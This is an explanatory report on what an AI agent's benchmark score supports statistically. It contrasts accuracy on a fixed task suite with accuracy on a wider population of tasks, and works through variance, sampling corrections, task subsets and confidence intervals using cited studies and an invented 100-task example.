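# What an AI agent's benchmark score supports: the tasks that were run or a wider population of tasks

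## Tasks, runs and the two questions a score can answer

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and takes many steps to finish a job. Developers compare agents with benchmarks. They give each agent a list of tasks, check whether it completed them, and publish the percentage it completed. Suppose a coding agent scores 50% on a benchmark of 100 software bugs. Saying that it "solves 50%" can mean that we should expect it to fix half of those 100 bugs, or that it fixes about half of all bugs of that sort, including bugs in a buyer's own code that have never been in a benchmark.

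The score is better evidence for the claim about the 100 bugs than for the claim about bugs in general. The evaluator has run the agent on all 100, so the only doubt about them is whether the agent would do the same on another attempt. A claim about bugs in general also depends on how these 100 were selected. Sometimes the narrower claim is enough. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test with public questions, where a learner who knows those questions will pass. Wang argues that on most benchmarks, people care about the underlying ability, not the particular questions.

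### The basic terms

A task consists of a fixed start state, an instruction and a scoring rule. In a bug-fixing task, the start state is a copy of the faulty code, the instruction is the bug report, and the scoring rule is a set of tests that the repaired code has to pass. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and in this report it either succeeds or fails. A task suite is the complete list of tasks in a benchmark. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, uses "trial" for a run, while reinforcement learning work such as *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "episode" and "rollout".

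"Agent" here means the model together with its harness, the software that passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results. The harness can greatly affect the score. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* by Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026), the model Fable 5.1 scored 47.5 points in one harness and 39.9 in another.

An agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in the next, because language models choose their words partly at random and one early choice affects all the later ones. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a suite of office work in business software, three runs from an identical start state scored between 0 and 67.9% of the available points. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) traced two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on a bug in the web framework Django. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens (words or pieces of words).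 At the 94th token, one went on with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first then searched only a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

Each task has a success probability, p, which is the share of runs that would succeed if the agent attempted the task many times from the same start state. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) points out that p depends on the agent and the scoring rule as well as the task. One agent may nearly always complete a task that another usually fails.

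The quantity that a score is meant to estimate is its target; statisticians call it the estimand. The two readings of "50%" have different targets:

- Fixed-suite accuracy is the average of p over exactly the tasks in the suite. With N tasks it equals (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)/N.
- Population accuracy is the average of p over a wider population of tasks, in which each task counts in proportion to how often it turns up.

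*New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls them benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Population accuracy weights each task by how often it occurs, which Milletarì and Kundu illustrate with a population of two tasks. One makes up 75% of the cases, and the agent succeeds at it with probability 0.2. The other makes up 25%, and the agent succeeds at it with probability 0.8. Population accuracy is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. If the two tasks were equally frequent, the same agent would have a population accuracy of 0.50.

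### A suite of 100 tasks

In an invented example, an evaluator runs one agent five times on each of 100 tasks. The agent always solves 40 of the tasks, never solves another 40, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the remaining 20 on any run. The first 40 tasks yield 200 successes, the second 40 yield none, and the 100 runs on the other 20 happen to yield 50. The agent therefore succeeds in 250 of 500 runs, a score of 50%.

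The average success probability is (40 × 1 + 40 × 0 + 20 × 0.5)/100 = 0.50, so in this case the score equals the fixed-suite accuracy. Results vary both between repeated runs of the same task and between tasks. The usual measure of both kinds of variation is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, runs on a task with success probability p average p. A success has probability p and is 1 − p above this average, while a failure has probability 1 − p and is p below it. The variation between runs of the task, measured as the average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). It is zero for a task that the agent always or never solves and highest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5. Run variance is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks. Task variance is the average squared distance between each task's p and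 the overall mean of 0.50.

| Tasks | Number | p | p(1 − p) | (p − 0.5)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 40 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Never solved | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Solved half the time | 20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average over all 100 | | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The run variance of 0.05 comes entirely from the 20 uncertain tasks, and the task variance of 0.20 entirely from the 80 settled ones. By the law of total variance, they add up to 0.25, the variance of a single run on a task picked at random from the list. Miller (2024) uses the same split to analyze language-model tests in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Wang calls the run variance prediction noise and the task variance data noise.

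An evaluator sees only a count out of five, not p. A task with p = 0.5 gives five successes or five failures in 2 of 32 cases, so one or two of the 20 uncertain tasks will probably look settled when they are not. On average, about 81 of the 100 tasks would show the same result on all five runs. This is close to the average of 79.7% that Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, when they ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming exercises. Those models wrote a single program per attempt, without tools, and agents' results seem to vary more between runs. Figures from Bjarnason and colleagues imply that about 63% of tasks would have the same result on all five runs for DeepSWE-preview in one harness, and about 73% for Devstral-2, a stronger model. The invented suite is therefore a little more consistent across runs than agent data tend to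 be, and a real agent may well have a larger run variance.

### What one holds fixed

The standard error is the usual measure of how far chance could have moved a score. It is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the scores we would get by repeating the whole evaluation many times. A 95% interval usually runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. The 95% means that if we repeated the evaluation many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the target.

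Both definitions depend on the idea of repeating the evaluation, so it matters what a repetition would change. With the 100-task suite, there are three possibilities.

The recorded runs are fixed, so anyone who recounts the log will find 250 successes in 500 runs. That figure describes only those past runs, so its standard error is zero.

**The tasks stay fixed and the agent runs again.** The results on 80 of the tasks stay the same, and the score changes only because of the 20 that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails. The quantity being estimated is fixed-suite accuracy. Orlanski and colleagues chose to estimate this for their benchmark, in which agents write software libraries for other agents. They had each agent build each of 15 libraries three times, compared each result with the average for the same library, and reported a 95% interval for the agent's expected score on a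 repeat of the same evaluation. Lasting differences in difficulty between the 15 tasks do not widen that interval.

**Only the process that produces tasks stays fixed.** In each repetition, the agent runs on a new list of 100 tasks from the same source. The next list might contain 46 tasks that the agent always solves and 33 that it never solves. The target is population accuracy, and chance affects the score through both the choice of tasks and the runs. Miller takes this view and assumes that a test's questions are random draws from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population". Evaluators can imitate drawing new lists by resampling the tasks they have. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well agents tune the settings of machine-learning models, does this 20,000 times to measure how much a result depends on which tasks are in the suite.

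Two benchmarks published within a few months of each other both report 95% intervals, but the intervals refer to different kinds of repetition. A reader who sees only a score of 50% with a margin of error cannot tell which kind of repetition the margin refers to.

Many evaluators try to make their results reproducible by fixing random seeds. A seed is the number from which a program derives its apparently random choices, so the same seed produces the same choices. Fixing the environment's seed, for instance in a simulator that places objects in a room, only sets the start state, which a task has to specify anyway. If fixing the agent's seed as well worked perfectly, every new run would repeat the old one, so the evaluation would have fixed runs and not just fixed tasks.

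In the 100-task suite, the agent would then either always solve or never solve each of the 20 uncertain tasks. If it solved ten of them, the run variance would drop from 0.05 to zero and the task variance would rise from 0.20 to 0.25. The score would repeat exactly, but only for that seed, and another seed might give 47% or 53%. Miller describes a similar shift when evaluators lower a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. In his example, the success probabilities on a true-or-false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Lowering the temperature to zero removes the variance between repeated answers and triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

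In practice, freezing does not remove all the randomness. Wang calls fixed seeds brittle because they work only for exactly the same model. Bjarnason and colleagues ran their agents ten times through the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and found that scores varied even at temperature zero. They attribute this to rounding and to the way servers process requests in batches. DeepSWE-preview, for example, scored from 18.2% to 21.4% in one harness. Its average at temperature zero was also 11 points lower than at its recommended temperature, so trying to remove the randomness had changed the agent being tested.

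### Chance error and selection bias

A score can miss its target by chance. The agent may have an unlucky set of runs, or a random draw of tasks may contain too many hard ones. These chance errors raise the score in some repetitions of the evaluation and lower it in others, and they shrink as the evaluator collects more data of the right kind. More runs per task reduce the error from the runs, but only more tasks reduce the error from the draw of tasks.

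Selection bias is an error that stays in the same direction however often one repeats the evaluation, because the way of choosing tasks favours some kinds over others. In the population of two tasks, accuracy was 0.35 because the hard task turns up three times as often as the easy one. A suite that lists each task once has an average of (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.50. With more attempts at both tasks, the score would settle closer to 0.50, which is 15 percentage points too high for the population.

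Adding more tasks does not help either if they are selected in the same way. If each of the two tasks were replaced with a large family of similar ones, a suite of 1,000 tasks with 500 from each family would still be 15 points off. The standard error would be small because it measures only chance variation, so the interval around 0.50 would be narrow and would miss the true value. Milletarì and Kundu make the same point about their own formulas, which treat tasks as independent draws from one population. They call this a modelling assumption that no benchmark guarantees, and warn that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. To remove the bias, an evaluator has to change how tasks are selected, or know how often each kind occurs in the population and reweight the results.

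None of this affects fixed-suite accuracy, because the listed tasks are themselves the target. The benchmark's makers cannot have chosen the wrong tasks for that measure, even if they picked every one by hand. Their choices matter only when someone uses the score to draw conclusions about a task that is not on the list.

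## Inference about exactly the tasks in the suite

When fixed-suite accuracy is the target, the tasks and their success probabilities are constants. Survey statisticians treat incomes the same way when they estimate the average income of households in a register. Each household's income is fixed, and only the choice of households to visit is random. They call this design-based inference because the probabilities come from the survey's design, not from a theory of how incomes arise. The register and the task suite are both finite populations, which are complete lists of the units a claim is about. With agents, the outcomes of the runs are random, and so is the choice of tasks if the evaluator runs only a random part of the suite.

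*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) lists some uses for which performance on exactly the tasks in the suite is the right target: reporting a result on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, and auditing a fixed collection such as an exam's item bank.

### Running every task

Suppose an evaluator runs each of N tasks R times. The success rate on a single task varies around its p with variance p(1 − p)/R, because averaging R independent runs divides the variance by R. The score is the sum of the N success rates divided by N. Variances of independent quantities add up, and dividing a sum by N divides its variance by N². The variance of the score is therefore

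(1/N²) × [p₁(1 − p₁)/R + … + p_N(1 − p_N)/R] = run variance/(NR).

The standard error is the square root of this variance. In the 100-task suite with five runs per task, the variance is 0.05/500 = 0.0001 and the standard error is 0.01, or 1.0 percentage point. The 95% interval runs from 48.0% to 52.0%. The formula does not include the task variance of 0.20.

A common shortcut is to treat the 500 runs as 500 tosses of one fair coin. That gives a standard error of √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points, more than twice the correct figure. Zhou and colleagues, according to Ye, found the same discrepancy in their repeated coding runs, where the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for a fixed set of problems.

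The discrepancy can be much larger. Ye considers a benchmark on which a model has p = 0 for half the problems and p = 1 for the other half. Every evaluation gives exactly 50%, so the run variance and standard error are both zero. With 100 such tasks and one run of each, the coin formula still gives a standard error of 5.0 points. Language models often come fairly close to this case, because their success probabilities tend to cluster near 0 and 1.

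Evaluators do not know p, so they have to estimate the run variance from the runs. For one task, the estimate is r(1 − r) × R/(R − 1), where r is the success rate observed on that task. The factor R/(R − 1) is needed because r(1 − r) alone is too small on average. A task with three successes in five runs contributes 0.6 × 0.4 × 5/4 = 0.30, and the average of these contributions over all tasks is an unbiased estimate of the run variance. With two runs per task, a task contributes 0 if its runs agree and 0.5 if they disagree, so the estimate is half the share of tasks with disagreement. In the 100-task suite, the two runs would disagree on about 10 tasks, which gives 0.05.

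With one run per task, the correction R/(R − 1) divides by zero, and no other formula can solve the problem. A log with one run on each of 100 tasks, 50 successes and 50 failures, could come from an agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, or from an agent with p = 0.5 on every task. The standard error is zero for the first agent and 5.0 points for the second. For a task run once, the average value of any statistic is a straight line in p, so it cannot equal the curve p(1 − p) for every p. Ye proves a more general result that includes this case.

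An evaluator with one run per task can still put an upper limit on the standard error. The run variance cannot exceed the total variance, which is 0.25 at a score of 50%, so the standard error for the 100-task suite is at most √(0.25/100), or 5.0 points. The correct value, based on a run variance of 0.05, is √(0.05/100), or 2.2 points.

### Running a random subset

Running an agent on every task can be expensive, so an evaluator might draw 40 of the 100 tasks at random, with every set of 40 equally likely. The score on those 40 estimates the accuracy on all 100. That score now also depends on which tasks happen to be drawn.

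Suppose for a moment that each task's p were known, so that the only error came from the draw. A single random task has a p that varies around the suite's average with the task variance, here written V. The mean of n independent draws would have variance V/n. But draws without replacement are not independent. Once an always-solved task has left the pool, the other 99 average slightly less than 0.50. Any two draws therefore have a small negative covariance, c, and the variance of their mean is

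[nV + n(n − 1)c]/n².

To find c, let the subset grow until it is the whole suite. The mean is then the same every time, so NV + N(N − 1)c must be zero and c = −V/(N − 1). Putting this back into the formula gives

(V/n) × (N − n)/(N − 1).

The second factor is the finite-population correction, which is 60/99 for a sample of 40 tasks out of 100. Statisticians usually approximate it by 1 − n/N, which is 0.60 here. It reduces the variance because the 40 tasks are a large part of the population they represent.

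The noise from the runs is separate. The agent still attempts each selected task only R times, and its luck on those attempts would be no different if the suite had a million tasks. This part of the variance is run variance/(nR), without a correction. The total is

run variance/(nR) + (task variance/n) × (1 − n/N).

With 40 tasks and one run each, the variance is 0.05/40 + (0.20/40) × 0.60 = 0.00425, so the standard error is 6.5 percentage points. Without the 0.60 correction, the standard error would be √(0.25/40), or 7.9 points.

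It is easy to go wrong here. Survey textbooks usually apply the correction to the whole observed variance, which is right for household incomes because asking a household twice gives the same answer. Doing the same with an agent's results shrinks the run noise as well, and gives √(0.60 × 0.25/40), or 6.1 points. At 40 tasks the mistake is small, but it gets worse as the subset grows:

| Tasks run once, out of 100 | Correct standard error | No correction | Correction applied to all variance |
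|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6.5 points | 7.9 points | 6.1 points |
| 90 | 2.8 points | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
| 100 | 2.2 points | 5.0 points | 0 |

In the last row, the mistaken formula gives a standard error of zero because the evaluator has run every task. Running every task removes the uncertainty about which tasks were drawn, but results still vary between runs, so a second pass through the same 100 tasks could easily give 48% or 53%.

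An evaluator can also use the formula to decide how to divide a fixed number of runs among tasks. With 40 runs, the standard error is 6.5 points for 40 tasks run once each and 15.6 points for eight tasks run five times each. It is better to spread the runs over as many tasks as possible and repeat some tasks to estimate the run variance.

### Unequal chances of selection

Evaluators may have good reasons to give some tasks a higher chance of being sampled than others. Suppose the suite has 60 short tasks and 40 long, expensive ones. The agent averages 0.70 on the short tasks and 0.20 on the long ones, or 0.50 overall. To save money, the evaluator draws 30 of the short tasks but only 10 of the long ones. Each task's chance of entering the sample is its inclusion probability, which is 0.50 for a short task and 0.25 for a long one.

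On average the agent solves 21 of the 30 short tasks and 2 of the 10 long ones. The plain success rate is 23/40, or 57.5%, which is too high because the sample overrepresents short tasks. Dividing each result by its task's inclusion probability corrects this, so that each short task in the sample counts as two tasks in the suite and each long one as four. The corrected total is 21/0.50 + 2/0.25 = 42 + 8 = 50 solved tasks out of 100.

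Statisticians call this Horvitz–Thompson weighting. It works for any outcomes, because a task with outcome y and inclusion probability π adds y/π to the estimated total with probability π and 0 otherwise, which averages to y. The evaluator does not need to know why long tasks are harder, or even that they are. But the evaluator must know the inclusion probabilities, and none of them can be zero. If the long tasks are left out altogether, no weights can correct for the omission. Very small probabilities make the estimate unstable, because a solved task with an inclusion probability of 0.02 counts as 50 solved tasks whenever it enters the sample.

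Fixing the number of tasks drawn from each group can also help when the groups are known in advance. Drawing exactly 24 short tasks and 16 long ones matches the suite's proportions, so the estimate needs no weights. The standard error falls from 6.5 to 5.8 points because a sample can no longer contain too many short tasks by chance.

### Using earlier results to choose the questions

Someone who knows how earlier models did on a benchmark can choose questions more efficiently. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) presents a method for this called Factorized Active Querying. It uses a table of which earlier models answered which questions correctly to derive a short list of numbers for each question and another for each model. The better a question's list matches a model's list, the higher the predicted chance that the model answers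 the question correctly.

To evaluate a new model, the method predicts the model's chance of success on every question, then draws one question at random, giving higher probability to questions whose outcome is hard to predict and questions that would reveal most about the model. After the model answers, the method updates its predictions and draws again. By default, it spreads 5% of the probability evenly over the whole benchmark so that no question's chance of being drawn gets too close to zero.

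Each draw gives a rough estimate of the model's accuracy:

average prediction over all N questions + (outcome − prediction for this question)/(N × probability of drawing it).

Suppose the predictions for 100 questions average 0.48. The method draws a question that had a 0.02 probability of being drawn and a 0.30 predicted chance of a correct answer, and the model answers it correctly. The estimate is 0.48 + 0.70/(100 × 0.02) = 0.83. One such estimate is of little use, so the final result is the average over all draws. Because the method divides by the probability of the draw, as in Horvitz–Thompson weighting, the second term averages to the true accuracy minus the average prediction over many draws. Adding the average prediction back leaves the true accuracy, so poor predictions widen the interval but do not bias the estimate.

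Wu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any number of draws. They also prove that, under some technical conditions, a 95% interval contains the accuracy on the full benchmark about 95% of the time when the number of draws is large. The proof requires draws with replacement, so the method can't use the finite-population correction. A guarantee for small numbers of draws is much harder to get. One standard inequality gave an interval of plus or minus 1.57 after 1,200 draws, which is useless because accuracy always lies between 0 and 1.

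The test used recorded answers from about 4,400 models on two sets of questions, one of about 12,000 and the other of about 9,500. The older half of the models served as history and the newer half as new models. With a complete history, the method needed between a fifth and a quarter as many questions as uniform random sampling for an interval of the same width. Against the best competing method in each setting, chosen with hindsight, the gain was 1.8 to 2.4 times. Coverage stayed close to 95%, including for the most recent models. The gain depends heavily on the history. When the method had no earlier results on the benchmark and could only transfer what it had learned from another one, the gain was at most 1.32 times.

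These were question-and-answer tests. Wu and colleagues consider agent benchmarks a natural use but did not try any, because running them on the same scale would take far more infrastructure. The smallest samples in the main experiments had about 240 questions, which is more than many agent suites contain, so it is unclear how well the large-sample guarantee would hold on a suite of 100 tasks. The theory also treats each outcome as fixed, so the guaranteed interval is for the score that one complete pass would have produced and leaves out run noise. In the 100-task suite, that score itself has a standard error of 2.2 points as an estimate of fixed-suite accuracy.

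### Questions about more than the average

An evaluator may want to know the share of tasks on which the agent is reliable, or how many it could solve at all with enough attempts, rather than its average score. Ye constructs intervals for such quantities on a fixed benchmark, using the number of successes in n runs of each task.

The method measures the share of problems that the model solves at least k times out of n. The usual variance formula, q(1 − q), uses only q, the average of the problems' probabilities of reaching k successes. If the problems stay fixed, the correct variance is the average of each problem's own variance. The usual formula is larger by exactly the variance of the probabilities across problems. This is the same split into run variance and task variance as before, applied to a count of successes instead of a single run.

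One possible score for the 100-task suite is the share of tasks that the agent solves in all five runs. The probability of solving a task in all five runs is 1 for the 40 settled successes, 0 for the 40 settled failures, and 1/32 for the 20 uncertain tasks. These probabilities average 0.406, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. The correct value for the fixed suite is 0.8 points, because only the uncertain tasks can change the count and each rarely does. Ye found a similar gap with a distribution fitted to real results on mathematics problems. With 128 runs per problem, the fixed-benchmark variance was typically about 6% of the usual variance.

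To turn this into an interval, the method tests every possible distribution of success probabilities over the problems. It calculates the expected counts and their variability under each distribution, and rejects the distribution if the observed counts are too far from the expected ones. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest value of the target among the remaining distributions. Ye proves at least 95% coverage for any number of problems and runs and any success probabilities, provided the runs are independent. The guarantee holds for many targets at once, including any chosen after seeing the data.

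In simulations with only 15 to 30 repetitions per setting, the intervals covered every target every time. A stricter check used 100,000 draws per setting and found that the true distribution violated the method's limits in at most 0.2% of them, when 5% would have been acceptable. The intervals are therefore wider than they need to be. A common alternative puts the observed success rates in place of the true probabilities and resamples the problems, but its coverage was too low in 41 of 135 simulated settings. One reason is that a problem with no successes in 32 runs may still have a small positive p, but this method treats it as zero. This does not bias the plain average, because observed rates are unbiased.

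Ye applied the method to two small language models, the second of which was trained further from the first by reinforcement learning. Each had answered 1,060 mathematics problems 128 times. The first model solved between 56.9% and 65.3% of the problems at least half the time, and the second between 67.0% and 72.4%. The ranges were wider for the share of problems that each model could ever solve, at 89.1% to 100% for the first and 87.1% to 100% for the second. The lower limits are the shares that each model solved at least once.

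Ye does not generalize about reinforcement learning from this one pair or claim that the intervals are always the shortest available. An existing method that handles one target at a time, with only a large-sample guarantee, often gave narrower intervals at 128 runs or fewer. The reductions in width apply only to the fixed benchmark and disappear when the target is a wider population of problems. Small suites also remain difficult, since in the simulations with 100 or fewer problems, the intervals for a quantity close to "ever solvable" were always more than 10 points wide, even with 512 runs per problem.

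### Small subsets of agent benchmarks

Researchers have also looked for small sets of tasks that reproduce an agent's full score. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 methods that choose tasks without using any agent's results. It tests them on published results from ten agent benchmarks, each with 45 to 607 tasks, and measures how far the success rate on the chosen tasks is from the rate on the full benchmark.

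Random sampling did about as well as theory predicts. On SWE-bench Verified, the score on a random half of the 500 tasks differed from the full score by 1.6 points on average for the median agent. At that benchmark's typical success rate of about 73%, the formula with the finite-population correction predicts an average error of 1.6 points, and without it 2.2. The correction applies to the whole variance here because both scores come from the same recorded runs. Rerunning the agent on the subset would add run noise to the error.

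Some rules did better than random sampling. The best rule overall groups tasks by features such as source repository, length and the presence of an error message, then takes one task from each group in turn. When it selected 20% of the tasks, its median error on SWE-bench Verified was 1.8 points, against 3.3 for random sampling. It had the lowest error on five of the ten benchmarks. But on USACO, which consists of programming contest problems, its error was 13.8 points, against 4.2 for random sampling.

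Other rules for choosing tasks had large errors. When Asgari and colleagues had a language model rate several aspects of each task's difficulty and ran the hardest 20%, the median error was 25.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 29.3 on USACO. That rule is meant to find failures quickly, and on SWE-bench Verified it found 53 in 100 tasks, compared with about 27 for random sampling. Another rule, which used other agents' results to pick the tasks closest to a 50% success rate, was off by 31.1 points on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research.

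Weighting cannot correct these errors, because it divides by each task's inclusion probability, and a rule that always picks the same tasks gives the tasks it leaves out a probability of zero. For the same reason, an estimate from such a rule has no design-based standard error, even when it is accurate. The grouping rule was accurate for most of the agents tested, but an evaluator cannot tell from the selected tasks alone whether a new agent is an exception. A random sample may have a larger error, but the evaluator can calculate its likely size.

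Selecting tasks of medium difficulty makes more sense if the aim is to rank agents, because tasks that nearly all or nearly no agents solve do little to distinguish them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% on seven benchmarks. The resulting rankings had an average rank correlation of about 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

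Scores were harder to predict than rankings. Ndzomga tested several methods of selecting tasks and measured how much of the variation in full scores a subset could predict. With the best method for each benchmark, the figure was 0.90 when one agent at a time was new, 0.65 when the new agents used an unfamiliar harness, and 0.54 when a random fifth of the agents were new. For unfamiliar harnesses on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, the figure was negative, so the predictions were worse than giving every agent the average score. Ndzomga therefore recommends using a reduced suite to report either rankings alone or predicted full scores with intervals, and advises against using one when someone needs an absolute score.

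Random subsets can also misrank agents. On Online Mind2Web, random subsets of about 86 tasks gave an average rank correlation of 0.81, but the worst gave 0.54. On SciCode, a coding benchmark, Ndzomga drew only four tasks at a time, to match the small number of medium-difficulty tasks. The worst draw had a correlation of −0.19, which means it tended slightly to reverse the order of the agents.

Suppose 20 tasks perfectly reproduced every agent's score on the 100-task suite. Evaluators would save most of the cost and still learn that the agent scores 50%. They would know no more than before about whether it fixes half the bugs in a buyer's own code, because the 20 tasks were chosen to represent the other 80, not tasks outside the suite. Ndzomga describes benchmark tasks as a convenience sample, meaning tasks that were easy to obtain.

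## Inference about a wider population of tasks

To say anything about bugs outside the suite, an evaluator has to assume something about how the suite's 100 bugs relate to all the others, usually that the suite's bugs are a random sample. In the superpopulation model, the suite's N tasks are independent random draws from a large, unseen collection of possible tasks, each with its own success probability p for the agent. Nobody has to be able to list the collection, and it may be partly hypothetical, such as all the bugs that programmers might one day report. The average p across the collection is the population accuracy, written μ below.

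The previous section treated each listed task's p as a constant, but here p is random because another draw could have selected a different task.

### The variance of the score

Suppose the agent attempts one randomly drawn task R times and has a success rate of r. The distance between r and the population accuracy has two parts:

r − μ = (r − p) + (p − μ).

The first part is the agent's luck in its runs, and the second is how much easier or harder the task is than average. Squaring both sides gives

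(r − μ)² = (r − p)² + (p − μ)² + 2(r − p)(p − μ).

Averaged over all possible draws and runs, the first term on the right is the run variance divided by R, and the second is the task variance. The third averages zero because r is on average equal to p, whichever task comes up. This is the law of total variance. The score is the mean of N such success rates, and they are independent because the tasks are independent draws, so its variance is

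(task variance + run variance/R)/N.

If the population has the same mix of tasks as the 100-task suite, the task variance is 0.20 and the run variance is 0.05. With five runs per task, the variance of the score is (0.20 + 0.01)/100 = 0.0021. The standard error is 4.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 41.0% to 59.0%. The formula is the same as the one for a random subset of a suite, but without the finite-population correction, because a hundred tasks are a negligible part of an unlimited population.

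Evaluators can estimate this standard error without separating the two kinds of variance, because the variance of the observed success rates across tasks already includes both. They compute the success rate on each task, take the sample variance of those N rates, divide it by N and take the square root. This works even with one run per task, which is not enough to estimate the standard error for the fixed suite.

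The pooled figure of 2.2 points is too large for the fixed suite and less than half the correct figure for the population. Miller warns against pooling because several answers to the same question are not independent draws from the population.

### Why more runs help so little

Repeating runs reduces only the run variance. The table shows what more runs and more tasks do to the standard error in the example:

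| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 25 | 2,500 | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 4.5 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.2 points |
| 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 1.0 point |

With unlimited runs, the evaluator would know the p of every listed task exactly, but the standard error would still be √(0.20/100), or 4.5 points, because the agent has never attempted the other tasks in the population.

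Repeating runs helps more when differences between runs account for more of the score's variance. In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the task variance is 1/12 and the run variance is 1/6. Two answers per question reduce the variance of the score by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. In the 100-task example the limit is a fifth, because the agent gets the same result on most of the tasks in every run.

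For some multiple-choice tests, an evaluator can remove the run variance without repeated runs by reading the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. This requires the model to answer in its first token. An agent that searches files and edits code over many steps has no single probability of this kind, so its evaluators have to run it repeatedly.

Repeating the same tasks does not reveal task variance either. Wang gives the example of a training curve, which plots a model's score on one benchmark at successive stages of training. A difference between two training methods looks reliable when one curve stays above the other, but both curves come from the same questions, so the graph doesn't show how the comparison might change with different ones.

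### What the assumption made possible

Miller supposed that a test's questions are drawn at random from a wider population, but did not argue that test makers really choose them that way. The assumption was meant to let evaluators study the skill behind a test with methods that other sciences already used for experiments. Developers commonly printed the highest score in bold without asking whether the lead was larger than chance would produce. Under the assumption, anyone who has the scores for individual questions can calculate a standard error.

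It also gave evaluators a way to check published error bars. The report on Meta's Llama 3 models was one of the few to include confidence intervals, and Miller found two errors in how they were calculated. The Llama team used the formula for right-or-wrong answers even on tests that give partial credit, which tends to make intervals too wide. They also treated questions about the same reading passage as independent, which probably made the intervals on those tests too narrow. In Miller's data for one such test, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

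Evaluators can also use the statistical model to decide how large a test has to be. Miller calculates that a test needs 969 questions to detect a true difference of 3 points between two AI models 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. This assumes plausible variances and that both models answer the same questions. With 198 questions, the smallest difference a test could detect is about 13 points if each model answers each question once, or 7.5 points if each answers ten times. Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. Agent suites are often much smaller, because each task needs a working environment and a reliable way to check the result.

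### Intervals for small suites

The interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) examines how well this approximation holds when there are few draws.

Their data included results from a 20-question tool-use test in which a model types out words using 26 tools, one for each letter. Some models got every question right or every question wrong. Their observed variance was zero, so the usual interval had zero width, incorrectly implying that 20 questions left no uncertainty. Other intervals extended below 0% or above 100%.

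Bowyer and colleagues measured the problem on simulated data, where the true accuracy is known. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1. For each one, they generated 200 sets of right-or-wrong results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). That made 80,000 datasets, and they repeated the whole experiment five times. They then counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, so it missed 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. It did worse on smaller sets. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed questions, also contained the true accuracy too rarely.

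For a single model with one result per question, they recommend replacing the usual interval with either the Wilson interval (1927) or a Bayesian interval. The usual method computes the standard error from the observed score. Wilson's method computes a standard error for each possible true accuracy and keeps the accuracies that lie within 1.96 of those standard errors of the observed score. For an agent that solves all 20 of 20 tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 83.9% to 100%. The Bayesian method starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely and updates on the results, which gives 83.9% to 99.9% for the same agent.

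The choice of interval matters much less when the score is near 50%. If an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks with one run each, the usual interval, based on the normal approximation, is 40.2% to 59.8%, and Wilson's is 40.4% to 59.6%. Wang considers the normal approximation adequate for more than about 100 questions. Bowyer and colleagues decline to give a threshold above which it is always safe, and point out that the alternatives are just as easy to compute.

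Neither replacement is suitable for pooled repeated runs. Applied to all 500 runs of the 100-task suite, Wilson's interval would be about as narrow as the pooled interval criticized above. Bowyer and colleagues offer a model for tests with several questions about the same passage, which can be adapted by replacing passages with tasks and questions with runs. Each task's p comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its mean θ is the population accuracy, and its concentration d determines how far individual tasks spread around that mean. The task variance is θ(1 − θ)/(d + 1). For the 100-task suite, 0.25/(d + 1) has to equal 0.20, so d is 0.25. The curve is then U-shaped, with p near 0 or 1 for most tasks.

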